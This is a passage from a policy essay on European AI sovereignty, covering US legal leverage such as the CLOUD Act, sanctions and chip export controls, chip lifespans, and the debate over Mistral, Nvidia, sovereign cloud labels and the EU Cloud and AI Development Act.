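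AI takes up only a few pages of the inquiry's diagnosis, under a heading about the start of new dependencies. Replacing an American office suite is slow and unpopular, but alternatives exist, whereas nobody in Europe makes one for Nvidia's chips.

### How the United States could use this dependence

The inquiry separates the risk of spying from the risk of a cut-off. American law provides for both.

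The CLOUD Act covers access to data. American investigators who want the contents of someone's files get a warrant from a judge and serve it on the company that holds them. The company can ask the court to cancel the warrant, but the act's own procedure for this applies only when the warrant conflicts with the laws of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain or Australia.

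On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. The law allows such transfers, though his second answer suggests that the American authorities seldom use this power against European public bodies.

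Encryption helps less with AI than with storage. A customer can lock stored files with a key that the cloud company doesn't have, but a model normally has to process readable text. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, though the inquiry considers technical barriers unproven. Using a European company doesn't entirely remove the risk either, because American courts can claim authority over foreign companies that do enough business in the United States. Mistral has a growing presence there.

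US sanctions can cut off a person's services without anyone reading their data. Once the US Treasury adds a name to its sanctions list, American companies are no longer allowed to serve that person. They check their customers against the list, so the suspension is more or less automatic. The United States listed Nicolas Guillou for his part in the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American sanctions don't bind European banks in the same way, but those banks often comply too because they use American card networks and make payments in dollars.

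Since 1996, an EU "blocking statute" has forbidden European companies to obey foreign sanctions that the EU has listed. The deputies criticise the EU for not acting in Guillou's case and warn that the United States could start using such sanctions routinely. That is a reasonable fear for judges and officials, but sanctioning Mistral or a French ministry would be a much bigger step than sanctioning one judge.

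The US Commerce Department can require a licence to export advanced chips, including chips made abroad with American technology, such as those TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan. It has used these export controls to restrict sales to China since 2022.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups by how freely they could buy advanced chips. France, Germany and eight other EU members could have bought without limits. The other 17, including Poland and Portugal, would each have been limited to roughly 50,000 chips over three years unless buyers obtained special approval. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The rule would have hurt France very little, but it would have split the EU's single market. Europeans had no say in publishing the rule or dropping it.

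A supplier can also favour other customers without any government order. Mensch told deputies that chips, memory and circuit boards were already scarce, so Europe could lose out if suppliers served others first.

The order of 12 June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the quickest effect. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. The order applied to people, not places, so a European data centre would not have protected customers. Americans lost access too, so such an order also harms the country that issues it. The shutdown was temporary, but European customers could do nothing to shorten it. By November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2.

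### What would happen to a model already running in France?

If a French operator runs the open-weight Mistral Medium 3.5 on its own Nvidia chips, an order like the one in June couldn't affect the operator's copy. The same would be true of a copy of an American open-weight model, or of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Mistral now offers on its platform. The CLOUD Act wouldn't stop the model either, because it concerns only the data.

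Sanctions on the operator would be more serious. Nvidia would have to end its support, and banks would probably refuse to handle the operator's dollar transactions. That would become a problem for Mistral within months, because it has $720 million of dollar debt.

An export ban would do its damage slowly, because chips already installed could keep running until they failed. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the chips can normally run without its authorization. Meta reported that faulty chips or their memory interrupted work 220 times during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia chips. If each fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year. The true figure is probably lower, since technicians can fix some faults with a restart and answering questions often strains the hardware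 less than training. At the 9% rate, a cluster of 13,800 chips would still have about 10,400 after three years.

The effect of losing updates is harder to quantify. The inquiry treats an interruption as a vulnerability in its own right, because software without security fixes becomes easier to attack. An army that keeps its machines off the internet could manage without updates for a long time, but the operator of a public chatbot couldn't. Both could still adopt new open-weight models, as long as these ran on the old chips and the old version of Nvidia's software.

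## What do the critics argue, and how do supporters reply?

Critics of "sovereign AI" range from technology investors to Green politicians. Some think Europe is too timid in pursuing independence, while others think it should pursue less of it.

### From American clouds to American chips

The investor Nathan Benaich (2025), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding*, called the reality behind the phrase "closer to digital colonialism". His example was the United Arab Emirates, which was spending $20 billion on a supposedly sovereign project with OpenAI that relied entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure.

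Lionel Laurent (2025) applied the argument to Europe in *Nvidia ‘Sovereign’ AI Goals at Odds With Reality*, a Bloomberg column published a week after the fair. He pointed out that Nvidia was losing $15 billion of Chinese sales to American export controls, while Bloomberg's analysts expected sovereign AI to add $10 billion to $15 billion a year. On 28 May, Huang had told investors that the $50 billion Chinese market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". European governments were therefore a convenient replacement for Chinese buyers.

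Nvidia has another reason to court them. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta buy a large share of its data-centre chips, but all four now design their own. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) explain in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* that Nvidia therefore supports smaller cloud companies. It invests in them, gives them early access to new chips and promises to rent some of their machines. Mistral's relationship with Nvidia fits this description well. The Economist's *Nvidia's lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies of a total of $200 billion in potential sales "over the coming years".

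Nvidia clearly gains, but its customers don't necessarily lose. A French bank that moves from Microsoft's cloud to Mistral's was probably using Nvidia chips already, so it gives up one American supplier and keeps the other. A bank that leaves Google might become more dependent on Nvidia, because Google runs much of its AI on its own chips.

Laurent also reports a comparison with national airlines, made on a panel he moderated. The argument was that an airline counts as national because of its flag and operations, and nobody minds who built its aircraft. He replied that airlines may be relaxed about this because Airbus exists. This seems right, and it is the comparison's main weakness, because a cloud company has no European chipmaker to turn to if it can't rely on Nvidia.

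Arthur Mensch replies that critics misunderstand the purpose of sovereignty. He told the Assemblée nationale in May 2026 that people should stop thinking of it as isolation and ask what leverage they have, as businesspeople do. In his view, Europe has nothing to bargain with if it imports all its digital services from the United States, but gains leverage if it makes some of them and exports a few.

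Mistral's exports give Europe very little leverage so far. Mensch said the company earned about 25% of its revenue outside Europe and was aiming for 1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. That would make its exports worth roughly €250 million, about a thousandth of the estimated €264 billion Europe sends to the United States each year for digital services.

ASML's exports matter far more, since no other company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But ASML makes some essential parts in San Diego, and halting its deliveries would eventually reduce the supply of chips Europe itself needs. Europe could threaten to halt them but would be very reluctant to do it.

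The argument works better for Europe as a customer. A ministry that could switch to Mistral can refuse a price rise from Microsoft, whoever makes the chips. Nvidia's interest in European sales also gives Europe an ally in Washington. The company publicly opposed the January 2025 rule that would have rationed chips to 17 EU countries, but its losses in China show that its influence is limited.

### Sovereignty as a product

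In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) object to the selling of sovereignty itself. They read Nvidia's blog posts tagged "sovereign" from 2019 to the end of 2025, along with material from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and several model developers. They argue that companies that sell sovereignty also get to define it, and that these companies define it as something technology can supply.

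Nvidia, for example, markets "sovereign AI" to governments as a way to control the technology, and "self-sovereign AI" to businesses as an advantage when governments scrutinise them. A government may therefore buy sovereign AI while companies in its own country buy the self-sovereign version.

Yew and colleagues compare Nvidia with Aramco, the Saudi oil company, when it was still American. Aramco called its business a partnership and presented itself as a builder of the Saudi nation. In the 1970s, new contracts gave oil-producing countries more formal control, but countries that couldn't examine what the companies were doing had little real authority over them. By analogy, a government has little control over a data centre it owns if it has nobody who understands how it works. They therefore want governments to measure how much technology the seller actually transfers.

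They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came for a resource the country already had, while AI companies bring the product with them. This makes the AI buyer worse off in one respect, because a government that seized a data centre would be left with chips that wear out, whereas one that nationalised an oil field kept the oil.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell "sovereign" cloud services in Europe. Amazon promises that customers can keep all their data in the EU, including records of how they have set up their systems. Microsoft makes a similar promise for its main services, and Google offers encryption and other controls. *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), a report from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, concludes that such offers fail to resolve Europe's main concerns, which are data confidentiality and continuity of service.

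The companies have a fairly good reply on continuity. Amazon says its European cloud could keep running if it lost its connection to the rest of the world, and that staff living in the EU would have a copy of the source code. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to store backup code in Switzerland. A court challenge can fail, and software becomes less safe without updates, but these measures could give customers time to leave. The companies' reply on confidentiality is weaker, because the European services still belong to American parent companies, which are subject to the CLOUD Act.

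Critics call it "sovereignty washing" when a product is sold as sovereign but a foreign company or government keeps important control over it. The French inquiry into digital dependence found that Ugap, the state's largest purchasing agency, had been helping to spread the practice. According to the inquiry's report to the Assemblée nationale, Ugap's catalogue listed VMware and Zoom, both American, as French. Ugap handled more than €2.6 billion of digital purchases in 2025.

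Ugap's president, Edward Jossa, had told deputies that American publishers received 44.5% of spending on the agency's software market. The inquiry found that they received 79% of spending on the 50 largest suppliers. The two figures cover different groups of suppliers, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Ugap had relied on a consultancy's data about where each supplier's parent company was located, and Jossa admitted that the method was imperfect.

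The deputies also criticised the American company Kyndryl for using the red, white and blue logo of Ugap's cloud market in its advertising. That looks like sovereignty washing in the ordinary sense. The errors about VMware and Zoom look more like carelessness by the French state, which better records would fix.

### Who may call a cloud sovereign?

SecNumCloud, the French security label, has the clearest test of sovereignty. Under the rules in force since 2022, the cloud provider must have its head office in the EU. No single shareholder from outside the EU may own more than 24% of it, and such shareholders together may own no more than 39%. Mistral might be close to the 39% limit, though it hasn't published its shareholdings.

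The SecNumCloud rules don't require European software. Bleu, a joint venture between Capgemini and Orange, was set up to offer a SecNumCloud service that runs on Microsoft technology. S3NS, which belongs to the French defence company Thales, does the same with Google's technology and obtained the label in December 2025. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, complained that Bleu would help Microsoft stay dominant when the label could have encouraged purely European services. Her complaint is reasonable as industrial policy, but the label is meant to protect data from foreign law, and a French operator running American software can do that.

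The EU has no equivalent of SecNumCloud yet. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would create one for cloud services that public bodies buy. It would have four "Union assurance levels", whereas SecNumCloud is a single standard that a service either meets or doesn't. Public bodies would assess the risks to decide which level they need. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the proposal as an attempt to extend ideas that countries have already tested, notably SecNumCloud.

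The proposal appears more flexible than the French label. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* points to a clause at the third level for recognising providers from outside the EU. An American-owned company might therefore reach the second-highest level, while SecNumCloud excludes it altogether. The proposal is not final, and Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) says the EU hopes to adopt it in late 2027. It adds that the Commission could later require private companies in some sectors to assess risks too.

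The cloud companies say even this goes too far. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google, argues that the EU Cloud and AI Development Act is discriminatory and risks severely fragmenting the market (Kasper Peters, 2026, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*). In *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, lawyers at the firm CMS call ownership and jurisdiction blunt and arguably ineffective tests of the risk.

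The critics' best evidence comes from Canada. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026), from ICLE, an American think tank that favours light regulation, cites a case in which Canadian authorities ordered the French company OVH to produce data it held in Europe. A European head office therefore doesn't make a company immune to foreign law. But OVH does business in Canada, which gave the authorities a way to reach it. The United States already has authority over every American cloud company, so ownership still changes the risk a good deal.

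Some critics think the proposal is too weak. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026) expect it to preserve the status quo. They argue that the Commission describes dependence as a problem of sovereignty but then treats it as one of information security. A very secure service can still leave its customers dependent on one company.

EU governments also disagree with one another. France wants strict rules, while the Nordic and Baltic countries and the Netherlands prefer to reduce the risks without excluding foreign companies, according to ICLE. They could easily compromise on the clause about foreign providers.

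### Can Europe separate AI from the cloud?

Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari, who work with the AI Now Institute, an American research group, think European policy has a more basic flaw. Governments pay for computing power to train models, encourage people to use AI, and assume that European companies will benefit. But a trained model has to answer users' questions every day, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the companies best equipped to run it on a large scale.

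These companies also sell the most popular closed models, which European clouds usually can't offer. That leaves European clouds with open-weight models, and the largest of those need expensive chips that sit idle until enough customers arrive. But customers won't arrive until the service is good. When Kaltheuner and Saari wrote in June 2026, the largest model available from the German provider IONOS had last led its field in mid-2024. Scaleway was further ahead, with a model that had been near the frontier in late 2025.

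Their main example is DeepL, a German translation company that had advertised that it used its own servers. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would also start using Amazon's cloud. Kaltheuner and Saari blame the market more than the company. DeepL's multinational customers wanted fast service everywhere, including for live speech, and no European cloud could provide it.

Critics also warned that new European data centres might end up serving American companies, because few others could fill them. Three weeks later, Microsoft agreed to rent capacity from Mistral. This supports their argument better than DeepL does, since Mistral had built its reputation on being the alternative to American companies. However, Mistral has since begun to offer the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so the supply of recent open-weight models in Europe is improving.

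Mensch agrees with these critics that AI and the cloud are "really the same thing", but he is more hopeful. He wants to start with AI, where he puts the gross margin at about 50%, and use the profits to build storage, databases and ordinary server rental later. Those services earn low margins, he told deputies, and a small company can't grow large by starting with them. Chinese companies managed to because they had enormous volume, which Europe lacks.

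This is a sensible plan for a company that can win AI customers, so the disagreement depends largely on whether Mistral can. Mensch admitted that American companies were still gaining market share in cloud and AI, though he saw signs of a change in AI. He also wants governments to buy from European AI companies, which would solve part of the problem Kaltheuner and Saari describe. But even if a ministry buys Mistral's chatbot, its staff might prefer ChatGPT.

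### A complete stack or a selective one?

In *Startups européennes et IA générative*, a 2025 study for the French institute Ifri, Hugo Le Picard rejects the goal of complete independence because he considers it unachievable in the short term and "not necessarily desirable". He writes that a race to build sovereign models mainly benefits Nvidia. Competition among American companies has led them to offer European start-ups cheap models and free cloud credits, and he thinks Europe should take advantage of these offers. He would keep supporting Mistral but put most of the effort into tools and applications, especially for industry.

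Le Picard's economic point is strong. A country can become richer by using a technology well even if it doesn't make it, and most of the gains from earlier computing came only after companies had reorganised their work around it. He co-founded an image-generation start-up, so he knows the position of these companies well, but he also has an interest in cheap access. That access is worth less if it can end suddenly, and he wrote in April 2025, fourteen months before Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models.

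EuroStack's supporters want Europe to build much more of its own digital technology. In *European Digital Independence*, Francesca Bria (2024) presents EuroStack as an industrial strategy in the public interest and argues that dependence on foreign clouds leaves sensitive data and strategic assets exposed to foreign policy. A later study that Bria led for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, estimated the cost at about €300 billion over ten years. At Mensch's price for data centres, the whole sum would buy roughly 7 gigawatts of AI computing, so it couldn't come close to matching the Americans at every layer.

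A company-led group with the same name has a more modest plan, in which European companies coordinate so that together they cover everything a customer needs. The inquiry's report gives this some support, citing an estimate that Amazon's cloud business earns 80% of its revenue from virtual machines, a basic product that French companies also sell. Sébastien Lescop, who runs the French provider Cloud Temple, told the Assemblée nationale that sovereignty and performance were compatible, though he has a commercial interest in saying so.

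In April 2026 the European Commission chose four European bidders, two of them groups of companies, to supply its cloud services. The contracts, worth up to €180 million over six years, show that European companies can meet a demanding buyer's needs, but €30 million a year is very little for four suppliers. One of the groups includes both Mistral and S3NS, so even the Commission's sovereign cloud will probably contain some Google technology.

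Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, looks for a position between these two. In *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), she rejects both the "illusion" of total technological sovereignty and resignation to being a vassal, and proposes selective sovereignty instead. The general idea is easy to agree with, but choosing which layers to include is hard because every industry can explain why its own is essential.

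One way to set priorities is to ask how quickly Europe would suffer if a supplier disappeared. Models and the computers that run them for hospitals and the army come first, because losing them would do harm within hours. Chip manufacturing matters too, but installed chips last for years, and a European replacement would cost far more. The test is less useful for ordinary businesses. The Centre for European Reform (2026) warns that Europe already adopts new technology slowly, and asks how far the EU can push companies away from foreign suppliers without making them less competitive. A bank that has to use a worse model is at a disadvantage every day, but benefits from the protection only in a crisis.

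### Does the slogan mask the dependence?

Mensch was open about this dependence in parliament, where he asked whether Europe could compete in AI without relying on non-European companies and answered "obviously no". Eleven months earlier, at VivaTech, he had called Mistral's new platform "completely independent".

Tom Ough (2025), a journalist who attended the event, noticed that none of the three men, Mensch, Huang and Emmanuel Macron, acknowledged the irony of buying sovereignty from an American company. Ough wasn't hostile to the project. He thought true AI sovereignty was close to a mirage for almost every country, but that partial dependence was much better than total dependence. That would have been a good argument for the project, but nobody on stage made it.

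Macron said the deal would "increase" French sovereignty, which is compatible with France still depending heavily on others, and he wanted France to make its own chips one day. Government announcements since then have been less careful. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said "we cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies behind hospitals and energy grids when she presented the Cloud and AI Development Act, as Katie Winearls reports in European Business Magazine. Sébastien Lecornu said much the same about tools developed by foreign powers. These statements are defensible as goals for Europe, but they are wrong as descriptions of what the new money and laws will achieve, because the data centres will still run on American chips.

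However, "masks" is too strong a word for the chips, because Nvidia's chief executive publicly announced the deal and the number of chips. The word fits better where the public can't check the facts, such as who hosts the French government's "sovereign" chatbot (still undisclosed in July 2026) or how much of Mistral's computing power comes from Microsoft.
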